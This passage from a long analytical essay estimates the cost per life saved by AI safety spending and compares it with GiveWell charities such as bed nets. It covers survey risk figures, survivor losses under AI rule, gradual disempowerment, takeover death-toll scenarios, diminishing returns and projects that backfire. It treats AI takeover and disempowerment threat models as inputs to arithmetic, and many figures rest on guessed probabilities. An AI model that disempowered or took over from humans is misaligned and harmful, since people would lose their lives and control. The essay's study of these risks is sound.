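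The new median equals Ord's 10%, so multiplying it by 8 billion and applying Lifland's price gives $375 again. But the 10% includes disempowerment in which nobody dies, and the survey question doesn't measure how large that share is. A researcher who thinks a takeover would kill everyone and one who expects a peaceful loss of control could both answer 10%, even though the first expects 800 million deaths on average and the second expects none.

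In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for AI safety leaders asked participants for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. If all 8 billion people die in either outcome, the median implies 2 billion expected deaths and a cost of $150 per life. If extinction accounts for only 5 of the 25 percentage points and nobody dies in the rest, expected deaths fall to 400 million and the cost per life rises to $750 (own arithmetic).

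In their comments, participants interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still strongly influenced it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third thought that if progress disempowers people, extinction is also quite likely.

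Like Ord's 10%, the merged answer leaves out catastrophes from which humanity recovers, so multiplying it by 8 billion doesn't even give an upper limit on expected deaths from AI. It misses some deaths from the partial die-offs that the tournament counted, and some that Christiano expected without a takeover. To estimate expected deaths, researchers would have to ask survey respondents how likely each of several death tolls is, and ask separately who would be in control afterwards.

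## How much survivors lose under AI rule

The estimates so far count only deaths, so they include no benefit from preventing a takeover that would leave everyone alive but miserable for decades. They are also not lowered if the survivors would have lived well under AI rule.

There are good reasons to count only deaths. GiveWell's benchmark is a cost per life saved, so counting only lives saved treats both sides alike. Death is also much easier to define than a bad life, and a donor who guesses how survivors would fare can reach almost any answer. Some people also deny that small losses to many people can add up to a death, for example that ten people each losing a tenth of the value of their remaining lives is equivalent to one person dying.

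But most people who care about those alive today care about how they live, and not just whether they survive. GiveWell (2025) gives weight to illness and poverty as well as death. Putting survivors' loss at zero is also an estimate, since it assumes that life under AI rule is exactly as good as life without it.

### Adding survivors to the formula

Let m be the mean death share and s the survivor loss, the fraction of the value of their remaining lives that survivors lose. Someone who dies loses all of it. Then:

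total loss = m + (1 − m) × s

cost per life = extinction-only estimate ÷ total loss

Saving a "life" now means either preventing one death or preventing an equal loss of value spread over several survivors. The survivor loss has to be averaged over people rather than over scenarios, so a takeover that kills 90% of humanity counts for less in that average than an equally likely one that kills no one, because it leaves fewer survivors.

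The table applies this to the reference estimate of $375 (own arithmetic).

| Mean death share | Survivors lose nothing | Survivors lose 10% | Survivors lose 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7,500 | $2,590 | $710 |
| 10% | $3,750 | $1,970 | $680 |
| 50% | $750 | $680 | $500 |

Counting a large loss to each survivor lowers the cost per life saved by only a third if the catastrophe kills half of humanity, but by about nine tenths if it kills 5%.

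If an AI catastrophe kills 5% of people and survivors lose nothing, AI safety costs $7,500 per life saved, compared with $4,500 for the programme. To match the programme, the total loss must reach 8.3%. Deaths account for 5 percentage points, and the other 3.3 require each survivor to lose about 3.5% of the value of their remaining life. The loss per survivor would have to be 1.9% to match bed nets and 6% to match vitamin A (own arithmetic).

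Survivors could also gain from AI rule, which would make their loss negative. If a takeover kills 10% of people and each survivor gains 5%, the gains cancel 4.5 of the 10 percentage points lost to deaths. The cost then rises from $3,750 to about $6,800, more than for any of GiveWell's four programmes. If each survivor gains more than 11%, the total loss is negative, so preventing the takeover would do people alive today more harm than good, even though the takeover would kill 800 million of them (own arithmetic). Many people would deny that survivors' gains can make up for that many killings. They could count survivors' losses but not their gains, but that choice favours AI safety and would need to be justified.

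### Life much as it is now, or better

Most people already have little say in how the world is run. In an online discussion, one commenter doubted that losing control to AI would change much for them if it killed nobody. Another replied that it depends on what the AI systems do. They might permanently stop humans from reaching other stars but let civilisation develop in its own direction, or they might manipulate people and reshape civilisation to suit their own preferences. Someone alive today would lose very little if humans could never reach other stars, but could lose a great deal if they were manipulated for the rest of their life.

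Others expect people to be better off. One commenter said humans could receive less than 1% of world income and still live very well, and thought this was more or less the default outcome. If the economy grew two-hundredfold, 1% of it would be twice everything humans earn today (own arithmetic). MacAskill expects that people would feel fine, which also suggests that survivors would lose almost nothing or even gain.

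Wealth and medicine under AI rule count as a gain only if people would not have had them anyway, and humans who stayed in charge of equally powerful AI might have had both. Figures in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, show how much this matters. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

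How much survivors lose under AI rule depends on whether preventing a takeover leads to superintelligence that serves people or to no superintelligence at all. If there would be none, the right comparison is with life today, and a survivor who lives out an ordinary 40 years loses nothing. But if superintelligence would provide medicine that lets people live 1,400 years, the same survivor loses 97% of that life. This is almost as much as someone the takeover kills loses, so the share of people killed hardly affects the total loss (own arithmetic). A child saved from malaria might also live to receive that medicine, which would raise the value of a life saved by the charities too.

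### What people could lose without violence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because all three depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. This dependence benefits even people with little power.

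If AI systems can do all of this work better or more cheaply, competition pushes firms and governments to use them. Governments that live off taxes on AI profits may neglect their citizens, as some oil states do. Repairing one part of the system can also weaken another. For example, state payments support people without jobs, but they also give the state more power over those people when it no longer needs them.

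Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than they are now, with less crime and better public services, but their votes and spending matter less and less. Human culture might flourish and still become marginal, as they think has happened to many Indigenous cultures in North America. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some can't afford necessities, though entertainment and pleasant drugs might stay cheap. A state with automated security forces also no longer has to fear protest.

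The survivor loss could be negative in the relative case, meaning survivors gain, and very high in the absolute case. The authors regard even the relative case as an enormous loss of human potential, whether or not quality of life falls below its present level. A near-termist would count only the part of that potential that people alive today would have lived to enjoy.

Gradual disempowerment may also kill people. Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly end in extinction, and they quote Andrew Critch, co-author of the taxonomy of omnicides, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control in a way that kills everyone. The death share should include deaths from hunger or pollution, so the survivor loss should cover only the harm to people still alive.

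*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If mass unemployment or political conflict stopped that progress partway, people might keep more control, though the upheaval itself would do harm.

A slow decline also limits how much people now alive can lose. Suppose they have 40 years left, and life is as good as it would otherwise have been for the first 30 and 10% worse for the last 10. They lose 2.5% of the value of their remaining years, which is less than the 3.5% needed for parity at a 5% death share (own arithmetic).

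### Outcomes worse than death

Bostrom asks whether people alive today would live longer on average if someone launched superintelligence. In his simplest model, the choice is between launching it now and never launching it, and x is the chance that it kills everyone. A launch raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. A footnote in the forum version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, suggests that the probability of doom could more generally be an expected fraction of the population. That makes room for survivors, but not for how well they live.

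One reader replied that Bostrom had neglected outcomes much worse than AI killing everyone, such as AI trapping large numbers of people in servitude. The reader thought such outcomes were typical when alignment narrowly fails, especially if powerful people align AI to themselves and rule everyone else forever. Someone had suggested that slightly altruistic rulers would set up reserves where the powerless could live happily. The reader answered that humans have other urges, including a wish to dominate, and saw no reason to expect altruism to decide most people's fate.

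Another commenter objected that servitude has no economic purpose once machines are better at everything, and that rulers who were selfish but not cruel might provide luxury and brainwash their subjects into gratitude. When asked for details, the first reader suggested staged wars, altered minds and selective breeding, but admitted they had nothing specific in mind. The objection makes mass servitude for profit unlikely, but it doesn't rule out cruelty for its own sake.

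Bostrom's model leaves out such outcomes because it gives life a positive value both before and after the launch. If every catastrophe instead left people alive for 40 years in misery as bad as ordinary life is good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 94%. If the new medicine kept them alive in that misery for 1,400 years, the limit would fall to about 49% (own arithmetic). The reply therefore seriously weakens Bostrom's result only if the misery lasts far longer than a normal life or is extremely intense.

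In the cost formula, a life worse than death counts as a survivor loss above 100%. Forty years of misery as bad as ordinary life is good would be a loss of 200%, because the survivor misses forty good years and gets forty equally bad ones. At a 5% death share, if survivors lose nothing else, a 1.8% chance of this for each survivor is enough for AI safety spending to match the $4,500 programme. If the misery lasted 1,400 years, a chance of about one in a thousand would be enough (own arithmetic). The comparison could then depend on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

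Much of the reader's argument concerns people ruling through obedient AI. This is not disempowerment as defined here, because some humans keep control. Ord's 10% estimate is for unaligned AI and may not cover it. Alignment research could make such rule easier by giving the rulers more reliable systems. A misaligned AI that was indifferent to people would have no reason to keep them in misery, so servitude under a misaligned AI would require one of the rarer motives Greenblatt considers, such as odd preferences or threats by another party.

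### What evidence could fix the number

Health researchers already measure how much people lose without dying. A disability weight rates the severity of a condition from 0 for full health to 1 for death. *Global, regional, and national burden of 12 mental disorders in 204 countries* uses weights from surveys, conducted in nine countries and online, where people chose the healthier of two described states.

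The next table uses disability weights from two other surveys, *Disability weight measurement for the severity of different diseases in Wuhan, China* and *Adolescent anxiety and depression*, which studied Dutch pupils. It assumes that living under AI rule is exactly as bad as having each condition in turn.

| Condition | Disability weight | Cost per life at a 5% death share (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
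| Ear pain (Wuhan) | 0.032 | $4,660 |
| HIV, with treatment (Wuhan) | 0.049 | $3,880 |
| Anxiety (Dutch pupils) | 0.24 | $1,350 |
| Metastatic cancer (Wuhan) | 0.29 | $1,150 |

The 3.5% needed for parity is slightly more than the weight for ear pain. But the uncertainty interval for ear pain runs from 0.004 to 0.109, which gives costs from about $7,000 down to $2,400 (own arithmetic). Even if we knew that AI rule was as bad as permanent ear pain, we wouldn't know whether the cost was above or below $4,500. The surveys also cover health, not freedom, and a scale from 0 to 1 cannot represent gains or lives worse than death.

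Another method is to ask how much of their life people would give up to escape a condition. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. One month in twelve is 8.3%, and if survivors lost that much, preventing a bloodless takeover would be as cost-effective as the $4,500 programme (own arithmetic). If AI rule would trouble people no more than illness troubled most of these patients, preventing a bloodless takeover would be no more cost-effective than the programme. People deciding on the patients' behalf underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time, so outsiders may also exaggerate how bad life under AI rule would be.

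Wellbeing research can measure more than health. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* compares higher consumption with preventing a child's death by their effects on self-reported life satisfaction, though it describes its results as preliminary. On a scale from 0 to 10, someone at 5 loses 3.5% of the value of their life if their score falls by 0.18 points and 0 is as bad as being dead. If 2 is as bad as being dead, a fall of about 0.11 points causes the same percentage loss (own arithmetic). The scale allows for lives worse than death, but researchers have to decide which scores count as worse. AI systems that shape culture could also make people report satisfaction with almost anything. Someone who thinks that contentment produced by manipulation is worthless can't use those reports to measure the loss.

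Evidence on political freedom points to a larger loss. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, asked people in Brazil, France and the United States to choose among imaginary societies. An overwhelming majority valued democratic institutions far more than income or anything else. But the choices were hypothetical, and all three countries are democracies, while people under authoritarian governments have less political freedom to lose. The experiments also compare democracy with income rather than with death, so estimating how survivors' loss compares with dying takes a further step.

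GiveWell's moral weights, which it uses to compare different benefits, could supply that step. GiveWell assigns 1 unit to doubling a person's consumption for a year, 2.3 to preventing a year of healthy life lost to disability, and 86 to preventing the death of a 40-year-old. A loss of 3.5% of those 86 units is about 3 units. If halving consumption is as bad as doubling it is good, that equals living on about 5% less for 40 years, and the 5% gain in the earlier example equals living on about 8% more (own arithmetic). Fairly small changes in living standards could therefore decide the comparison when the share of people who die is low, even without counting the value of freedom.

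GiveWell has not yet modelled autonomy or subjective wellbeing in depth, and it calls its present approach to moral weights unsatisfactory. In 2025 it commissioned new surveys in Kenya and India, which the research organisation IDinsight describes in *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said no number of cash transfers would persuade them to give up saving one more child's life. Nearly all respondents said no amount of cash would persuade them to give up access to family planning for a young woman who was not yet pregnant.

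GiveWell thinks greater autonomy may be one of the main benefits of access to contraception, so this answer comes closer than the health surveys to measuring how much people value control over their own lives. But family planning also affects health and income, and IDinsight treats the result as preliminary. A refusal to trade also can't be converted into a number for the formula. People who would not trade a child's life for any amount of cash might want to count only deaths, while those who would also refuse any amount for family planning might consider a permanent loss of control almost as bad as dying.

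## What AI safety money prevents, and at what price

Almost every cost per life above is based on the assumption that spending $3 billion cuts AI risk by 1%, and that the cut applies equally to catastrophes that kill everyone and those that kill few people. But some real projects would make a takeover less likely, others would make it less deadly, and some would do nothing or make things worse.

### Preventing takeovers or making them survivable

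By Greenblatt's estimates, an AI takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise kill an average of 35% of people, which gives an overall average of about 51%. If a $3 billion prevention programme lowered the chance of a takeover from 10% to 9.9%, it would save about 4.1 million lives on average, at about $730 each (own arithmetic).

A survival programme with the same budget moves 0.1 percentage points of probability from extinction to survival under AI rule, perhaps by giving AI systems the slight concern for people that Greenblatt thinks would usually be enough. In those cases, 65% of people survive instead of none. That saves an expected 5.2 million lives, at about $580 each (own arithmetic). The programme doesn't make a takeover less likely, and humans still lose control permanently, so the probability of existential catastrophe stays the same. Anyone who judged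 the programme by that probability alone would miss the lives it saves.

The comparison looks different on other views of how deadly a takeover would be.

| Assumed death toll of a takeover | Cost per life, prevention programme (own arithmetic) | Cost per life, survival programme (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: 25% chance of extinction, 35% die otherwise | $730 | $580 |
| MacAskill, if survivable takeovers kill nobody: 20% chance of extinction | $1,875 | $375 |
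| MIRI, with Greenblatt's toll for survivable takeovers: 90% chance of extinction | $400 | $580 |

A near-termist who agrees with MacAskill should therefore care much more about making the rare lethal takeovers survivable than about preventing takeovers in general. On MIRI's view, preventing takeovers saves more lives. MIRI's researchers would also doubt that anyone knows how to build an AI that cares even slightly about people.

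But equal shifts in probability may not be equally hard to achieve. On Greenblatt's figures, a tenth of a percentage point is 1% of the takeover risk but 4% of the extinction risk. If $3 billion removed 1% of either risk, the survival programme would save only 1.3 million lives, at about $2,300 each. To match the prevention programme, it would have to remove a little over 3% of the extinction risk (own arithmetic). Nobody has estimated the price of reducing each risk separately, so the table doesn't show which programme a donor should fund.

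The survival programme also looks worse if life under AI rule is bad. On Greenblatt's figures, the two programmes do equally well if survivors lose about 12% of the value of their remaining lives, and prevention does better if they lose more (own arithmetic). If survivors would be better off dead, the survival programme does harm.

Money could also reduce deaths in takeovers that humanity would survive anyway. For example, better pandemic defences might save lives if rogue AI systems used engineered viruses. Lowering the average death toll of these takeovers from 35% to 34% would save 6 million lives, more than either programme in the example, without changing the chance of a takeover or of extinction (own arithmetic).

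### Saving the species but few of its members

Refuges, by contrast, could prevent extinction while saving few living people. Suppose a $3 billion shelter for 10,000 people lowers extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, and only its occupants survive in those scenarios. The expected number of living people saved is ten, at $300 million each. To match the $4,500 programme's cost per life, the shelter would have to hold about 670 million people (own arithmetic). A longtermist might still think the shelter an excellent purchase, since 10,000 people could rebuild.

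So a price for reducing existential risk doesn't convert directly into a price per life. If half of a portfolio's risk reduction came from refuges, multiplying the whole reduction by 8 billion people would make the portfolio look twice as good at saving lives as it is.

Some disaster preparation avoids this problem. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) consider foods that people could produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms. They cite an estimate that if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for five years, about 90% of the war's survivors would die, because the world stores only about half a year's food. Feeding them would save billions of lives as well as the species. The same preparations might help in an AI catastrophe that ruined harvests, if the AI left people free to use them.

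Work against extreme risks can save lives in smaller disasters too. A commenter on Lifland's estimate gave the example of vaccine platform research, which protects against engineered pandemics and also helped against COVID. The commenter was less confident that AI safety work has such benefits. If it does, estimates that include only existential catastrophes overstate its cost per life saved.

### Prices that donors said they would pay

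Lifland listed $125 to $1,250 per life for existential-risk work in general, alongside his $375 for AI. He took this range from a proposal for a fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion for each reduction of 0.01 percentage points in existential risk. Such a reduction saves 800,000 lives if every catastrophe kills all 8 billion people. If catastrophes kill half of humanity on average, the range becomes $250 to $2,500 (own arithmetic).

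As another commenter objected, these are prices that someone was willing to pay, and they don't show that anything can be bought at those prices. Similarly, a proposal that GiveWell should fund charities that save a life for $500 wouldn't show that such charities exist. The author who proposed the prices was comfortable with $100 million for 0.01 points and leaned slightly against paying $1 billion. When asked about the method, the author described extrapolating from a project that grant-makers had recently become willing to fund, then adjusting for bias and for how much money might arrive later. Ten months after first giving the numbers, the author thought there were more reasons to raise them than to lower them.

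The author defined existential risk as anything that would permanently deprive humanity's descendants of more than half their potential, which includes disasters that kill nobody. Some of the projects the author found most promising aimed to help civilisation recover after a catastrophe. Both facts make the cost per living person higher than Lifland's range. The author thought the second fact was a moderate problem, since many other donors preferred AI work, which they expected to save nearly everyone or no one.

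Other people answered the same question, but their figures aren't independent support. One respondent started by expecting grants for the long-term future to do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants, which save a child's life for $4,250, and worked back to a cost of $34 million to $340 million per 0.01 points. The respondent called this the wrong method. The estimate can't help anyone decide whether AI safety beats global health, because it assumes that from the start.

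Open Philanthropy's attempt to find a use for its last dollar led to a much higher figure. Forum members used an interview with one of its researchers to derive a cost of about $20 billion per 0.01 percentage point reduction in risk, or $25,000 per life saved, even assuming the catastrophe would kill everyone. But this was a deliberately pessimistic estimate for pandemic research, and the researcher thought AI work was more cost-effective at the time.

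### Prices built from the cost of researchers

Denkenberger and colleagues' model estimates that AI safety spending saves the lives of people alive today for $16 to $12,000 each. This assumes that a catastrophe would kill 9 billion people. If it killed half that many, the range would be $32 to $24,000 (own arithmetic).

They assume that about 500 people will be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, each costing about $6 million over a career. That is $3 billion in total (own arithmetic), the same as in Lifland's calculation. They guess that doubling the amount of work might avert between 0.1% and 10% of bad scenarios, with a mean of 3%, whereas Lifland assumed 1%. They also assume that each new researcher draws others in, so that hiring one person adds 2.3 people to the field on average.

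Using the mean of every input gives a cost of about $60 per life saved. If only the effect of doubling the work changes, the cost ranges from about $20, if doubling averts 10% of bad scenarios, to $1,900, if it averts 0.1% (own arithmetic). The estimate of this effect is not based on any experiment or record of past results. The model is also generous in counting the extra recruits' work but not their pay, as its authors acknowledge. Including their pay would raise the $60 to nearly $150 (own arithmetic).

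A separate estimate measures AI safety careers in "microdooms" averted, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. It assumes that the risk from AI is above 20%, and uses three models of how much one more person would reduce it. In the first, expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 percentage points at a constant rate, so each recruit averts about 10 microdooms. In the second, which has diminishing returns, each recruit averts 49. The third assumes that the 350 people already in the field have lowered the risk by 10 points, and that a tenth of them account for 90% of that reduction. The median person then averts 31 microdooms, and the mean is 286.

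All three models must assume the whole field's effect to calculate one person's. The model that assumes 350 people have removed 10 percentage points of risk is therefore not evidence that they have. The estimate's conclusion, that each career averts at least one microdoom, is more cautious than its models. Averting one microdoom is worth 8,000 lives if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

The microdoom estimate doesn't include the cost of a career, but combining it with the $6 million career cost used by Denkenberger and colleagues gives a cost per life. The next table also includes a large AI project from a 2023 cost-effectiveness model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes. A commenter who worked through the model's default values found that spending $8 billion to $20 billion would reduce existential risk by about 0.6%.

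| Estimate | Cost per life if everyone dies (own arithmetic, except the first two rows) | Cost per life if half die (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed fund, $100 million to $1 billion per 0.01 points | $125 to $1,250 | $250 to $2,500 |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | $16 to $12,000 | $32 to $24,000 |
| One microdoom per $6 million career | $750 | $1,500 |
| 10 to 49 microdooms per career | $15 to $75 | $30 to $150 |
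| Large AI project, if 0.6% means percentage points | $170 to $420 | $330 to $830 |
| Large AI project, if 0.6% means a fraction of a 10% risk | $1,700 to $4,200 | $3,300 to $8,300 |

The last two rows have the same ambiguity as Lifland's 1%, and it again makes a tenfold difference. Most of the estimated costs are below GiveWell's, but the estimates aren't independent, because they come from a small group of people who read one another's work. Each also depends on someone's guess about how much spending can reduce the risk.

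Lifland had seen people who work on AI risk claim much greater progress per dollar than he assumed. He distrusted these estimates, suggesting that believing in one's work helps motivation and that people who think a problem is tractable are more likely to choose it as a career. Others who discussed his post thought even his 1% was too optimistic, given the projects donors could fund.

### What the next dollar buys

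Donors need to know what an additional dollar would achieve, which may be much less than past dollars did on average. Lifland noted that the most obviously good grants in AI safety seemed far more effective than the last ones to receive funding.

A commenter who had written about this for 80,000 Hours' newsletter thought the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was probably very cost-effective, but expected returns to fall as spending grew. The world would probably spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades, and maybe hundreds, so an additional donation would probably do 10 to 100 times less good per dollar than the first billion did. The commenter concluded that a strict near-termist could easily prefer bed nets.

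If Lifland's $375 is right for early spending and later money is a tenth as effective, the extinction-only estimate rises to $3,750, and the break-even death share against the $4,500 programme is 83%. AI safety then saves lives more cheaply than the programme on MIRI's view of the death toll, but not on Greenblatt's, where it costs about $7,300 per life. If later money is a hundredth as effective, AI safety is more expensive than the programme on both views (own arithmetic).

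Lifland found such a steep decline plausible but not obvious for AI. Researchers had not yet agreed on the field's basic methods, so there might be no easy discoveries for the first billion to use up. He was also unsure whether past work had done any good beyond building up the field, and if it hadn't, later spending could hardly do less good.

Many people in these discussions assume a gentler decline, in which each doubling of total spending reduces the risk by the same amount. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion then achieves as much as going from $10 billion to $20 billion. Let S be the money spent so far and r the fraction of the risk that one doubling removes. Write P for the probability of catastrophe, N for the number of people alive and m for the mean death share. One doubling saves r × P × N × m lives. The next dollar provides 1 ÷ (S × ln 2) of a doubling, where ln 2, the natural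 logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. Therefore:

cost per life = S × ln 2 ÷ (r × P × N × m)

Suppose the world has spent $10 billion on AI safety and each doubling of that spending removes 1% of the risk of catastrophe. If the risk is 10% and a catastrophe would kill, on average, half of the world's 8 billion people, a doubling would save an expected 4 million lives. Multiplying $10 billion by 0.69 (the natural log of 2) and dividing by 4 million gives a marginal cost of about $1,730 per life. If the risk is 1%, the cost is about $17,300 (own arithmetic).

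The $10 billion is only an illustration, and the result is proportional to it.

| Money already spent | Cost per life at 10% risk (own arithmetic) | Cost per life at 1% risk (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $170 | $1,730 |
| $3 billion | $520 | $5,200 |
| $10 billion | $1,730 | $17,300 |
| $30 billion | $5,200 | $52,000 |

AI safety saves lives more cheaply than the $4,500 programme until total spending reaches about $26 billion at a 10% risk, or $2.6 billion at a 1% risk (own arithmetic). In 2022, when donors had pledged over $1 billion to AI safety, Denkenberger and colleagues based their estimate on a total of $3 billion, which they considered conservative.

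The figure for S depends on what counts as safety spending. A narrow total would cover grants to independent researchers, and a broad one would add what AI companies spend on salaries and computing power to make their own systems safe. The value of r has to be estimated for the same total. Doubling the grants alone would probably do less than doubling all safety spending, so using the narrow S with the r for the broad total would make donations look much more cost-effective than they are.

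For a donor who expects others to keep spending, S should also include money that will arrive later but still in time to help. If the danger is a few years away rather than decades, others will spend less before it arrives, so S will be smaller and the next dollar worth more, although new researchers will also have less time to achieve anything.

In the model by Denkenberger and colleagues, early money can have another advantage because recruits attract other recruits. An extra researcher could eventually add between 0.75 and five people to the field. A value below one would mean that hiring one person expands the field by less than one person, perhaps because someone else would have taken the job.

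Donors can avoid some of these problems by asking what a particular organisation would do with more money. Rethink Priorities has since developed a model that rates charitable funds by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the projects they support. Estimating a fund's cost-effectiveness still requires a figure for how much its projects reduce the risk, but not an average over the whole field.

### Money that does nothing, or does harm

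Most AI safety projects may have no effect on whether a catastrophe happens, and some could make one more likely. Research that makes AI systems easier to control can also make them more useful to companies, which might then build powerful systems sooner.

The 2023 model from Rethink Priorities runs 150,000 simulations and randomly selects in each one whether the project succeeds, has no effect or backfires. For a large AI project, the default values give a 97.3% chance of no effect. If there is an effect, it has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. These values are placeholders that users can change, and Rethink Priorities warns against treating the results as definitive.

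Some readers thought that $8 billion or more should buy better odds. One of the model's developers replied that money matters only if the technical problem is moderately hard, because no amount of money will solve a very hard problem and someone will solve an easy one without the extra funds. Researchers who find a solution still have to persuade companies and governments to adopt it.

A high chance of failure doesn't change the cost per life if the estimate already accounts for it, as Lifland's 1% presumably does. But on the model's defaults, the average benefit is 1.6% of what a success would achieve, so for a single $3 billion project to cut the risk by 1% on average, a success would have to remove about 61% of all AI risk (own arithmetic). Rethink Priorities considered it implausible that any one project could remove a significant portion of a threat.

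The 1% is easier to believe if the money pays for many separate projects. If 30 independent projects each had the default odds, there would be a 56% chance that at least one had some effect. Each success would then need to remove only about 2% of the risk (own arithmetic).

If the original estimate left out harm caused by the spending, counting that harm raises the cost per life. The table starts from $750, the reference estimate at a mean death share of one half, and treats it as the cost per life if every effect of the spending were good.

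| Chance that an effect is good | Size of a bad effect, compared with a good one | Cost per life (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | $750 |
| 70% | 30% | $1,230 |
| 70% | 100% | $1,875 |
| 55% | 55% | $2,480 |
| 55% | 100% | $7,500 |

With the model's default odds, AI safety keeps most of its lead over top charities. It loses that lead only if donors can barely tell helpful projects from harmful ones and the harmful ones do as much damage as the helpful ones do good.

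A companion study described twelve hypothetical projects for reducing existential risk, several of which had a 45% chance of raising the risk if they had any effect. In the most cautious scenario, spending $1 billion produced an average net reduction in risk of only about 0.002 percentage points, which is $12,500 per life if catastrophes kill half of humanity. In a more optimistic scenario, which the study still treated as possible, the reduction was 0.072 points, or about $350 per life on the same assumption. A project would also need that assumption, and a reduction of 0.0056 points per $1 billion, to match the $4,500 programme's cost per life (own arithmetic).

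Denkenberger and colleagues left harmful outcomes out of their calculation because they thought such outcomes unlikely and saw no reason they would affect AI safety more than resilient foods. That simplification is reasonable for comparing those two causes, but less so for a comparison with bed nets, which have no similar chance of helping to cause a global disaster. The low end of the calculation's $16 to $12,000 range therefore needs particular caution.

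Donors who dislike risk may object to more than the average estimate. One commenter who examined the 2023 model's output reported that nearly all the estimates for the large AI project were negative under the methods that allowed for risk aversion. The commenter mainly concluded that donors should try harder to find out whether a project would help or harm before estimating the size of its effect.

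The model also samples each input independently, and Rethink Priorities cautions that correlated inputs could reverse the results. Its example concerns the distant future, but the same problem can arise when counting only people alive today. Suppose a successful project prevents takeovers that would have killed 20% of people on average, while a project that backfires causes extinction. With the default odds, the expected deaths from backfiring then equal nearly two thirds of the expected lives saved. If the prevented takeovers would have killed less than about 13% of people, the project causes more deaths on average than it prevents, even though it makes a catastrophe less likely (own arithmetic).

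## How the global health benchmark is measured

GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life also contain guesses, but GiveWell can check many of those guesses against trials, surveys and delivery records. Nobody can do this for the effect of AI safety spending on the chance of a catastrophe.

### From trials to a cost per life

GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) includes a worked example for a $1 million grant in Uganda. Buying and delivering a bed net costs the donor $4.25. People use about 63% of the nets, 1.8 people sleep under each net in use, and 17% of those people are under five, the age at which malaria is most dangerous. Dividing $4.25 by those three numbers gives about $22 per young child protected, so the grant protects about 45,000 children.

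Campaigns hand out nets every three years, but nets tear and lose their insecticide, so GiveWell counts only two years of full protection. It estimates that 0.64% of unprotected young children in Uganda die each year from malaria and associated causes, and that nets reduce those deaths by 51%. The number of deaths prevented is then

45,000 × 2 × 0.64% × 51% ≈ 294

and $1 million divided by 294 is about $3,400 per death prevented.

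GiveWell derived the 51% from randomised trials. A pooled analysis of these trials found that giving out nets reduced malaria cases by 45%. GiveWell then adjusted for differences between the trials and present conditions, including mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide. The result is higher than 45% because only about 70% of the nets in the trials were in use.

GiveWell's final figure for Uganda is about $5,000. Most of the increase comes from a 32% reduction in the estimated benefit, to account for the chance that other funders would have paid for the nets anyway. That reduction alone would raise the cost from $3,400 to $5,000 (own arithmetic). GiveWell's staff thought the right reduction could easily be as low as 14% or as high as 58%, which would make the cost about $4,000 or $8,100 (own arithmetic).

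The trials don't show how many children die of malaria, and records of causes of death are poor where the disease is common. GiveWell therefore takes malaria deaths from a global statistical model and assumes that malaria indirectly causes another 0.75 deaths for each one. It calls this a highly uncertain best guess. Without the indirect deaths, the initial $3,400 would be about $5,950 (own arithmetic). In 2026 GiveWell was still working on a better estimate of how many children malaria kills.

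The cost per life also omits some of the nets' benefits. Children who avoid malaria may earn more as adults, and this accounts for 32% of the benefits GiveWell models in Uganda. Counting these higher earnings would be like lowering the cost per life from $5,000 to about $3,400 (own arithmetic), though GiveWell says it is nervous about relying so heavily on speculative evidence about income.

### How uncertain GiveWell is

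GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, also from 2023, gives a range for the whole calculation. In a simplified model, nets in Uganda do 18 times as much good per dollar as giving poor people cash. GiveWell put a 25% chance on the true multiple being below 7 and a 25% chance on it being above 27. If the cost per life saved varied inversely with the multiple, a $5,000 estimate would have a range of about $3,300 to $12,900 (own arithmetic).

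That range is wide for one of the best-studied programmes in global health, but its highest figure is only four times its lowest. Lifland allowed for his estimates to be off by a factor of 10 to 100.

Health estimates can also be badly wrong. GiveWell (2017) says it once relied on published figures from a large reference work on disease control. In 2011, its staff found errors that had made one of these figures wrong by a factor of about 100. GiveWell has since done its own analyses, but it doesn't take the results literally, and it also considers an organisation's track record and the strength of the evidence.

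### Why the 2025 totals do not give a price

In the year to January 2026, GiveWell directed $427 million to health and development programmes that it expects to save about 86,000 lives, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. That is about $4,970 per life saved, which appears to confirm the benchmark.

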